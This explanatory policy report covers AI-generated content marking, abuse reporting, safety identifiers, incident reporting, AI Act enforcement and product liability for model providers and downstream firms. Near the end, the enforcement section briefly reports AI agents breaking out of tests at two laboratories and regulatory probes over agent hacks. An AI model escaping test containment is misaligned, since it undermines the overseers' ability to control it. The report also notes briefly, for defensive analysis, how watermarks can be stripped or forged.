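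The company could make 300 cards, create five altered copies of each (shrunk, cropped, recompressed, mirrored and screenshotted), and run all 1,500 images through the supplier's detector. If the detector found the watermark in all 300 screenshots, the company could be 95 per cent confident that it misses the watermark in less than about 1 per cent of screenshots (3 ÷ 300). Running the detector on 300 ordinary photographs would give a similar check on false alarms. Most of this is easy to automate, and the company can use the supplier's results for harder tests, such as deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

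If the model marks nothing, the company has to supply every part itself or buy it.

| Task | The model marks its pictures | The model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Keep the record and sign the finished card | Create the record and sign the finished card |
| Watermark | Check that the app's editing doesn't destroy it | Buy or build a tool that adds one to finished pictures |
| Detector | Direct people to the supplier's tool, after checking that its results are clear | Run a free public detector, or pay a specialist to |
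| Testing | Test the effect of the app's own editing | Also test accuracy and resistance to attack, unless a specialist supplies results |
| New model version | Confirm that it still marks pictures, then repeat the editing tests | Check a sample, since the watermark doesn't depend on the model |
| Change of supplier | Make sure people can still check old cards | Nothing, if the company keeps its own marking |

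The company can watermark finished images, audio and video without its supplier's help, because specialists sell tools for this. It also gains some independence, since it can change models without changing its marks. But a detector is a lasting commitment, and a lot for four people selling birthday cards to take on. If a company that has signed the Code replaces its detector, it must make sure the new one can read the old marks, and if it closes down, it must make its own detector available to the authorities.

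The screening firm is in a worse position because it receives the assistant's replies after the model has chosen the words, and changing them could alter their meaning. Conventus Law judges that watermarking finished text doesn't yet meet the accepted state of the art. It advises such firms to do whatever is feasible, such as keeping a searchable log of generated text, and to write a dated explanation of why they can't do more. A signatory to the Code can't rely on logging alone, so the firm might be wiser not to sign until it has a supplier that watermarks text.

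Marking at the model level also makes detection simpler for the public. If every company that builds on a popular model used its own watermark, someone checking a suspicious picture might need thousands of detectors. One watermark in each model would reduce that to a few. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a way to make their detectors work together, such as a shared detector or a readable signal in the content that shows which detector to use.

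### How much content carries a reliable mark

How widely AI-generated content is marked depends mainly on the type of content. According to Conventus Law, signed metadata with a watermark was close to an industry convention for images by late July 2026, after the main companies converged on it in May. Video was slightly behind, and audio had partial coverage. One major provider was watermarking text in its consumer products, but nobody had confirmed whether it also watermarked text sent through the API.

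It is harder to establish how well the marks work. The Code requires signatories to test whether marks survive cropping, rotation, changes of format, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and deliberate attack, but it sets no minimum success rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company uses its own, so a buyer can't compare one supplier's 99 per cent success rate with another's. Signatories must show their compliance documents to regulators on request, but customers have no right to see them. The card company's test of 300 cards may therefore be the best evidence it can get.

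### California's rule for licensees

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942 of 2024, applies to companies that make publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and offer a free tool that detects it. AB 853, signed in October 2025, moved the law's start date from January to 2 August 2026.

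When the company licenses its system, the contract must also require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Each violation carries a penalty of $5,000, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation.

This law could be more useful to the card company than the European rule, because a large supplier has to build the marking in and has a strong reason to make sure it stays there. It is less clear whether an app that only calls a model through an API counts as a licensee under the law. The law also doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help the screening firm. Smaller suppliers fall below the threshold, though their customers may need the help just as much.

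From January 2027, AB 853 also requires large online platforms to look for standard provenance data and show users what they find, and forbids them from knowingly removing that data. In the EU, the Code and the guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks.

### What marking can prevent

Marking works best when nobody is trying to defeat it. A newspaper can check a reader's picture for a mark, and a platform can label a marked video automatically. If a customer forwards an AI-generated birthday card as a joke, the mark is evidence that it was a joke. The Code recommends, but doesn't require, including the system's name and the time of creation in the metadata. With those details, an investigator also learns which company to ask for records.

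Article 50(5) of the AI Act says that people must receive the required information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when somebody decides to verify the content. Most viewers won't check, and a person who believes a fake video has no reason to. Organisations that publish deepfakes must add a visible label, and the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the machine-readable mark isn't enough. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media has no labelling duty under the Act.

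The lack of a mark is also weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures circulating online are AI-generated, 60 per cent of those come from tools that mark their output, and 80 per cent of the marks survive editing. These rates are invented, but they would be fairly good in practice. A detector would identify 300 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 144 of the AI-generated pictures. The other 156 would be among the 856 pictures without a readable mark, or nearly one in five. People who learned to trust unmarked pictures could be easier to fool than before.

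Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a model that doesn't mark its output, or download an open-weight model and remove the code that adds the watermark. They can also copy an AI mark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it, so the Code requires signatories to test for tampering as well as removal. Some harm doesn't depend on deception. A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake, and the EU has banned systems that make such images.

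## Reporting abuse and sharing incident information

A victim can use a mark to identify the company whose app made a picture, but the abuse continues until someone who can stop it hears about it. Suppose a man uses the greeting-card app to harass a former partner. He uploads her photograph, orders a picture of her beside a gravestone with her name on it, and sends her a new version every day. A safety classifier would probably let his requests through, because other customers order gravestones for Halloween cards and only someone who knows the two people can see the threat.

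### From the victim to the model provider and back

The victim has the cards and knows who sent them, but she may not know which app made them, because messaging services often remove metadata from pictures. She also has no account with the app, so she can't use a report button that only customers see. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* guide advises developers to give users an easy way to report problems, such as an email address, and to have a person monitor it. A public form would also let victims report problems.

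The app company holds the man's account details, the photograph and perhaps a log of his requests. It can close his account in minutes and keep the records for the police. But the report may lead to nothing if its four staff rarely check the inbox, or if the company deletes its logs after a few days. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* page advises developers to store an ID with each call to the model so that they can find particular content later. The ID would also help the provider find the requests in its own records.

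A company may decide not to report violations to the provider. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, a whole organisation can lose its access after repeated violations, and the guide contains no exception for violations that a company reports itself. A provider that wants these reports should promise not to count them against the company that sends them.

The model provider can check whether customers of other apps make similar requests, and it can change the model for all of them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes changing the reward models, which score the model's answers during training, or adjusting the standing instructions of a model already in use. Changing the instructions is quicker. For the cards, the provider could instruct its image model not to show a named person beside their own gravestone, though this would also block some jokes between friends.

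The provider should then warn its other customers, since the same request would work in their apps. Some providers publish accounts of the abuse they find. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and estimates how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each attack. Security specialists can learn attackers' methods from the report. Its oldest cases were about nine months old when it appeared, though Anthropic may have warned the affected companies sooner. A card company needs something simpler, such as a short message that describes the fault and the setting to change.

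Even a reporting system that loses most complaints can reveal a pattern. If this kind of abuse occurs once in 10,000 cards, an app that makes 1,000 cards a month will have one case every ten months and will probably treat it as a one-off. Across 500 such apps, there would be 50 cases a month. Say that one victim in five finds the right app and complains, half of the apps pass the complaint on, and the provider can trace half of those. It would still receive

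50 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5

usable reports a month. These rates are invented, but the provider would notice the problem long before any single app did.

The developer guides from OpenAI and Anthropic set no deadline for answering an abuse report, and Anthropic's published enforcement figures don't include response times. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have 14 days to answer a request for documentation. A company therefore has a firmer claim to a reply when it asks for technical details, such as the maximum size of an image, than when it reports a customer who is terrorising somebody. In either case, the company can complain to the Commission if the provider breaks the Act.

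### Blocking one user without cutting off the app

All of an app's requests reach the provider under the app company's account, so the provider normally can't tell which customer sent them. Under the checks OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. One customer could therefore cause an app with 20,000 customers to lose access.

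OpenAI's answer is the safety identifier, a code that stands for one customer:

1. The app creates the code, usually by hashing an account number or email address. A hash function turns text into a string of fixed length that is hard to turn back.
2. The app sends the code with every request.
3. OpenAI checks the requests and links any suspicious ones to the code.
4. OpenAI may hold back replies to that customer while it runs further checks.
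5. If OpenAI is highly confident that the customer has broken its rules, it blocks the code. The customer's later requests fail, and everyone else's go through.
6. The app company looks up the account behind the code and decides whether to close it.

A programmer can add the identifier with a few lines of code. OpenAI recommends it but doesn't require it. The app must send it separately through each of OpenAI's interfaces, so a company that adds it to text requests but not image requests gets only part of the benefit.

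The identifier might not stop the man with the gravestone cards. OpenAI accepts identifiers with image requests, but the guide currently lists only suspicious biological or chemical activity as grounds for restricting one. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page describes a similar system for hacking. Under that system, if the app sends identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily suspend only the affected user, after warnings and a human review; otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. For now, the app company has to find and ban users who harass people itself.

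A company can ask OpenAI's support staff to lift a cybersecurity suspension before its seven days are up. But OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier it has blocked under its general checks, even if the block was a mistake. The app could give an innocent customer a new identifier, but a dishonest company could do the same for an abuser.

Anthropic also accepts an optional hashed ID for each user. Some companies reach models through an intermediary, which adds another place where the ID can be lost. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* page explains how its service passes one identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta under the name each provider uses. The *User tracking* page of OpenRouter, another intermediary, warns that requests without an identifier share a single identity for the whole account, so one customer's violation can affect everybody. Providers could reasonably require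 identifiers from apps with many users, because most of these apps already have an account number to hash.

### What the identifier reveals

Hashing an email address gives limited privacy protection. The provider, or a thief with its records, could use a modern graphics card to hash a billion known addresses and check for matches in seconds. Two apps that hash the same address in the same way would also send the same code, so the provider could connect a person's use of a card app with their use of a mental-health app.

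The app can prevent both problems by using a random code or mixing a secret key into the hash, but then the provider can't recognise an abuser who moves to another app. That is a reasonable trade-off for a company selling birthday cards, but it is harder to accept for software that helps chemists plan experiments.

A better hash doesn't hide the contents of the requests. The gravestone order contains the victim's face and name, and the code ties it to everything else the man has ordered. Innocent customers' orders are linked in the same way. The app company can still match each code to a person, so it has to treat the codes as personal data under EU law and tell customers that it shares them.

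### Account bans and repeat registration

Account bans often depend on a tool from the provider. Even with a user identifier, the provider doesn't know who the blocked person is, so the app company has to keep them from coming back.

A ban stops an abuser only until he opens a new account. If the app bans him after ten cards and he needs two minutes to register again, he can open 30 accounts in an hour and make 300 more cards. Each new account also gets a new code, so the provider's block on the old code doesn't apply to it. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, but a blocked visitor may be able to get a new one by starting a new session.

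OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Its suggestions for checking customers include linking registration to an existing account, such as Gmail, and asking for a credit card or ID card. These checks make it harder for blocked users to return, but honest customers also have to go through them, and some people have no credit card. A developer that charges its customers has the easier option of refusing payment cards it has already linked to a banned account.

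Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The August 2025 edition gives 690,000 for the same months of 2025. This increase doesn't show that harmful misuse grew at the same rate, because the 2026 total can include accounts of people who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The figures also don't show how many banned people returned with a new account, which would be the best test of whether the bans work.

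Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often, wrongful bans would total about 1.2 million. The real figure is probably lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. But many of them might register again or switch to another company's model instead, and their cases would not appear in the appeal figures.

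### Researchers who report flaws

A researcher who tests whether a filter works may send the same requests as an abuser, and a provider that sees only the requests may ban both. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from such researchers. It found that 64 per cent had a channel for disclosing security flaws, but only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned flaws specific to AI.

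Model providers were the most likely to mention AI flaws, while many companies that build applications had only a generic security policy. The policies focused on technical faults, although most real incidents involved harmful content. A researcher who found that the card app would make threatening pictures might therefore be told that this wasn't a security flaw, even though the app was causing harm.

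The largest model providers offer more ways to report flaws. OpenAI has a coordinated disclosure programme, in which researchers give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list public vulnerability reporting and a bug bounty for model safety, under which the company pays people who find certain faults.

The Code's safety chapter, available in full on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, adds some protection for researchers who test systemic-risk models. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication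 by more than 30 business days.

This protection appears in a measure about evaluators whom the company chooses by published criteria and gives free access, so it doesn't clearly cover someone who finds a fault without an invitation. Providers could extend it to anyone who meets the same conditions. Some abusers would then claim to be researchers when caught, but providers could address this by asking researchers to register a test account beforehand.

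### What companies must report to the authorities

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Code sets deadlines for the first report.

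| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must explain the cause, including any safeguards that failed. A report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it's not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice.

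The gravestone cards would qualify only if they caused serious harm, such as severe damage to the woman's mental health. Even then, the 15-day deadline starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved, so it never starts if the app company doesn't pass on her complaint.

The Code does little to prevent this. Under Measure 9.1, signatories must look for incidents in sources such as media reports and research papers. They must also make it easier for downstream firms, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". A provider could argue that this phrase doesn't oblige it to set up a channel. Deleting the phrase would remove that excuse, at a small cost to the 5 to 15 companies that the drafters expected the chapter to cover.

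### Incidents that companies need not share

Providers of high-risk systems will have their own reporting duty under Article 73 when the postponed rules start to apply. Under these rules, information reaches the authorities much more reliably than it reaches other companies. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a November 2025 CERRE paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, identified gaps in information sharing in both directions between model providers and the firms that use their models.

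| Who learns of a serious incident | Whom they must tell | Whom they need not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | The model provider |
| Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities | The model provider |
| Provider of another AI system, such as the card app | National authorities, if it has reason to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | The model provider |
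| Provider of a systemic-risk model | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Downstream providers |
| Provider of a less powerful general-purpose model | Nobody, under the Act's incident rules | Downstream providers |

If the logistics company discovers in 2028 that its CV tool has been ranking women lower, it must tell the screening firm immediately. The firm must report the problem to the national authority within 15 days if it breaches equality law that protects fundamental rights. Neither company has to tell the model provider, whose model may have the same effect in fifty other hiring tools. If the provider does find out, it doesn't have to warn the firms that sell those tools.

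The screening firm would probably contact its supplier if it wanted a repair, but a firm that switched to another model instead would have no reason to. Meyers and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have wanted to spare providers of less powerful models from monitoring their customers' systems. That is a good reason not to make those providers search for incidents, but it hardly justifies letting them keep quiet about incidents they already know of.

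Article 25(4) could fill part of the gap. From December 2027, the screening firm can argue that its written agreement with the model provider must include incident warnings. The card company can't make that argument because its app isn't high-risk.

Meyers and colleagues propose that companies set up a shared database of incidents, with a standard form for reports. They point to two precedents. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system gives each software flaw its own number, so people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. The US aviation regulator runs a central service for exchanging safety information. An AI database would need to withhold details that could help attackers until companies had time to fix the fault. Companies would also need an assurance that sharing safety information with competitors wouldn't break competition law.

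Under the paper's proposal, industry would create the database, and the Commission would step in only if companies didn't. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. One weakness of a voluntary database is that a company that reports an incident risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors.

Shared information helps companies find much of the child sexual abuse material they report. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against the digital fingerprints of known material. This works because people circulate the same files repeatedly. But each gravestone card is a new picture, so companies would have to share a description of the abuse, and somebody would have to read it.

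Meyers and colleagues also suggest that cloud services and model platforms pass on warnings, since they are already in contact with the companies that use them. This would probably help the card company more than an incident database. Its four staff are unlikely to search one, but they would read an email from their supplier about customers who order gravestones with a living person's name.

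## Enforcement and liability when a provider falls short

Suppose the screening firm asks its model provider for the documentation that Article 53 requires and, two months later, has received only a link to a marketing page. The standard contract probably doesn't mention Annex XII, and switching models would mean repeating all the firm's tests. Since 31 July 2026, the firm has also been able to complain to the European Commission.

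### The complaint channel

Article 89(2) of the AI Act gives downstream providers a right to complain about a model provider. The screening firm and the greeting-card company qualify, but the logistics company doesn't because it only uses the CV tool. It also can't use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* for this purpose, because the form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the model providers' duties.

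To complain, the firm fills in and signs a form in any official EU language and emails it to the AI Office. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions* page, the firm must give the provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions it thinks the provider has breached, and its reasons. The European Commission also asks the firm to explain why it counts as a downstream provider, and encourages supporting documents. A dated request to the provider, the provider's reply and a list of the missing Annex XII items would make a strong complaint.

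Article 53 protects companies that are still planning to build on a model, but the Commission offers its complaint channel to providers of systems that already contain one. A firm that is still choosing a model needs the documents most, yet it may have no formal right to complain if a supplier refuses to provide them. Many other disputes with suppliers also fall outside the channel.

| The firm's problem | Where it can go |
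|---|---|
| The provider won't supply the Annex XII documentation | The Commission, under Article 89(2) |
| The provider has signed the Code but misses its 14-day deadline | The Commission, if the delay also amounts to a breach of Article 53 |
| The model came out before August 2025 and has no documentation | Nowhere until August 2027, when the duty starts for older models |
| The supplier of a high-risk system's model refuses a written agreement | The authorities that enforce Article 25, from December 2027 |
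| The provider withdraws a model version without notice | A court, if the contract promised notice |
| The provider ignores a report about an abusive customer | Usually nowhere under the AI Act |

After the firm submits its complaint, it gets a reference number, and the AI Office tells it if the complaint is ineligible. Article 89 sets no deadline for a decision. If the complaint leads the European Commission to open proceedings, the procedural rules in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) require it to hear the firm's views before closing them without a fine. But the regulation does not oblige the Commission to open proceedings, so the firm may never be able to use this right.

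### Accusing your own supplier

A downstream firm can't complain about a provider anonymously, although the Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially. Under the implementing regulation, the accused provider can't see the file until the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. It then receives the documents cited in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A few outside lawyers and experts may read nearly everything in full, but they may not pass it on to the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from them too.

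These rules protect a complainant's secrets better than its identity. The provider already has the firm's original emails, so a complaint about missing information on Polish warehouse CVs would identify the firm even with its name blacked out. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps personal data from complaints for ten years after closing a file. PPC Land expects the lack of anonymity towards the provider to affect how often companies use the complaint channel.

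That expectation seems right. Article 89 doesn't prohibit a provider from closing a complainant's account or declining to renew its contract. Contract or competition law might, but a firm of 20 people could lose its customers long before a court ruled. The AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but only from eligible individuals with a professional connection to a provider or deployer.

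Lawmakers could reduce the risk of retaliation by letting a trade association complain on its members' behalf, so that the provider couldn't easily tell which members had raised the problem. They could also require the provider to keep serving a complainant on the same terms while the case was open. Without such protection, the complaints process will mostly suit firms that have already left their provider or are big enough that it wants to keep them.

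### From dialogue to fines

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It may use its formal powers where these prove insufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page. Those powers are:

1. **Requesting information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation that the provider had to draw up, and anything else it needs to assess compliance.
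2. **Testing the model.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this where the information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can seek as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights.
3. **Requesting measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with Article 53, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
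4. **Imposing a fine.** The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine is €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 per cent of turnover for larger ones. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks up to €300 million, while one with a turnover of €50 million risks up to €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover. Unlike the rules on marking, Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small companies, although every fine must be proportionate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to act, and each formal request for information restarts that period,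 up to a limit of ten years.

The screening firm would gain more from an order under Article 93 than from a fine, because Article 101 gives complainants no share of the fine or other compensation. The Commission could order the provider to hand over the missing documents. Withdrawing the model, however, would stop the firm's own product from working. An urgent order blocking a model requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, so late paperwork would hardly justify one.

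### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia.

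Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Henning in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these included developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

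None of these accounts mentions the information that providers owe downstream firms. The requests may still have covered it, because Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation. But theft and copyright evidently came first. That is understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests at two laboratories, though firms that need the documents have no public sign that the Commission is checking.

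The most advanced cases also concern those escapes. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further requests in October and that formal proceedings could open in December or January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing their replies. No complaint from a downstream firm and no fine on a model provider under the Act appears to have become public. The Commission keeps complaints confidential, so some may have been filed without public knowledge.

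### Compensation for injured people in the EU

Under compensation law, unlike the AI Act, the injured person starts the case and receives the money. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless.

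The directive counts software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer authorised its integration. A rented language model very probably qualifies as a component. The victim of the gravestone cards could therefore claim against the card company and the model provider, and if both were liable she could recover the whole sum from either.

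She would have to show a medically recognised injury to her mental health, because distress alone isn't enough. Proving a defect would also be difficult, since a court would ask what safety the public could expect from an app that somebody deliberately misused. But the abuser's part in the harm wouldn't by itself reduce the companies' liability. If she presented a plausible case, the court could order them to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, and would presume a defect if they refused.

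A woman whom the CV tool ranked too low couldn't use the directive. It covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, and its recitals exclude discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim. She would have to rely on equality law, which is aimed mainly at the employer. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

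Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person, but they have more freedom to divide the damages between themselves. Suppose the card company pays €100,000 in damages for a defect in the model, and its contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees of €6,000. If national law upholds that limit, the card company bears the other €94,000. The directive expressly lets a small software supplier agree with its customer that the customer won't seek repayment, but it offers no similar protection to a small customer of a large supplier.

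A component maker also has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. In a case about the CV tool, the model provider would cite the firm's scoring instructions as the source of the defect. The firm would need records of what the provider had told it and which model version it had used, so the documentation and logs that help it build a safe product would also help it defend itself.

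### American rules for component suppliers

In the US, product liability is mainly state law. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which summarises the case law. Under Section 5, a component supplier is liable if its component is defective and the defect causes harm. If the component is sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

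A model that writes a convincing threat when asked to isn't obviously defective, because novelists need that too. A claimant might therefore have to show that the provider helped design the card app. This gives providers a reason not to help with safety, since one that sends an engineer to help the company choose its safety settings may look more like a participant than one that only supplies the model. The commentary to Section 5 limits this problem, because under it technical advice about a component doesn't by itself amount to substantial participation.

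A manufacturer can be liable for failure to warn if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court explained when a supplier may leave it to its customer to warn the product's users. The supplier must either warn the customer adequately or sell to one that already knows or should know of the danger. In both cases, it must also reasonably rely on the customer to pass the warning on.

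By that standard, a provider that knows its model handles threats badly should tell the card company, and a sentence in a 200-page system card might not be enough. Relying on a company of four people would be less reasonable than relying on a bank with its own testing department. The rule therefore gives providers a reason to send small customers clearer warnings, though it can't make customers act on them. Courts are still working out how far product liability applies to software.

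Discrimination claims also take a different path in the US. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue claims against the maker of hiring software as an agent of the employers that used it. The maker's position resembles the screening firm's, so the ruling extends responsibility beyond the employer to the software maker, but not to a separate company that supplies a model.

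### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known attempt to hold an upstream AI company liable began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. The app's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing services to the app.

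In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer, because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google denied any role in designing or managing the app.

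At that stage, a court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, along with families in several similar cases. Garcia never had to prove the allegations at trial, no jury decided whether Google was responsible, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

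The ruling is still a warning to model providers that a claim against them can survive long enough to be worth settling. But Google's ties to Character Technologies were unusually close. In 2024 it paid for a licence to the company's technology and rehired its founders. A provider that sells the same API to 100,000 customers could argue that it took no part in designing any of their products.

### Proposals in Congress

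Federal law doesn't settle these questions, and three proposals would settle them differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. A company that deploys a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive rights under it.

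Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give a developer immunity from certain lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals make when using its tool. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the model's documentation, explain known failures and keep the information current. This comes closest to a duty to supply information, but a developer could decline and accept ordinary liability. The Act probably wouldn't cover the CV tool, since recruiters generally don't need a licence.

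The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might cover an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, but it is a poor fit for a threatening picture that a user deliberately requested. None of the three proposals is law. The two Senate bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Colorado's new law, which provides for dividing fault between developer and deployer, will be in force by then.

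### Does liability produce help?

Providers can respond to the risk of lawsuits by making their models safer and telling customers what goes wrong. They can also issue excessive warnings, ban risky uses or stop selling to certain markets, as DuPont did with medical implants. In the 1980s, DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, which used a few cents' worth in each of its jaw implants. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. It won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the material, and in the 1990s it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants.

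The comparison with DuPont fits a model provider whose customer pays €50 a month to build a medical product. One lawsuit could cost the provider more than that customer would ever pay, so banning medical use would be the cheapest response. The comparison fits less well for important markets such as hiring and health care, which are worth far more to model providers than implants were to DuPont. A provider that abandoned them would lose the business to its rivals.

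Character.AI responded in part by ending open-ended chats for users under 18 in autumn 2025, while it faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators. That was probably the safest choice for some teenagers, but it also shows that companies under threat of liability may remove a feature rather than repair it. The case also involved a company changing its own app rather than a supplier giving its customers better tools.

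Disclaimers should be less attractive in the EU. Under the recitals to the new directive, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect. A provider doesn't gain a defence by avoiding testing either, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, not on what the provider knew. Even so, lawyers may advise against writing down a suspected weakness that a court could later order the company to disclose. An employee who wants to send the screening firm a frank list of failures will have to persuade the lawyers first.

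The US Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 shields companies that only supply materials or parts for implants from liability, unless they failed to meet the agreed specifications. A similar rule for AI could provide that answering technical questions, supplying a classifier or helping a customer test its product doesn't count as taking part in the product's design. A provider would lose the protection if it hid a failure it knew about or supplied a model that didn't match its documentation.

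## The economic argument for placing duties on providers or users

According to *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work, economists who studied accidents until about 1960 mainly asked how best to compensate the victims. Calabresi and the economist Ronald Coase asked instead how the law could keep down the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. For AI, the question is whether a euro prevents more harm when spent by the model provider, by the downstream firm, or by the police on catching the person who misused the model.

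### The least-cost avoider

Calabresi's best-known answer is to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the least-cost avoider. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) reaches this principle in steps. If nobody is sure that an activity is worth its costs, the party best able to weigh its benefits against those costs should bear them. For accidents and pollution, this is usually the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If lawmakers can't tell who that is, they should place the costs on the party that can most easily pay or persuade the least-cost avoider to act.

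That last step matters for AI because lawmakers will often be unsure. A model provider already has contracts with its customers, so it can offer them a discount for switching on a filter. The woman who receives the gravestone cards has no contract with anyone in the chain, so leaving the loss with her would give nobody a reason to act.

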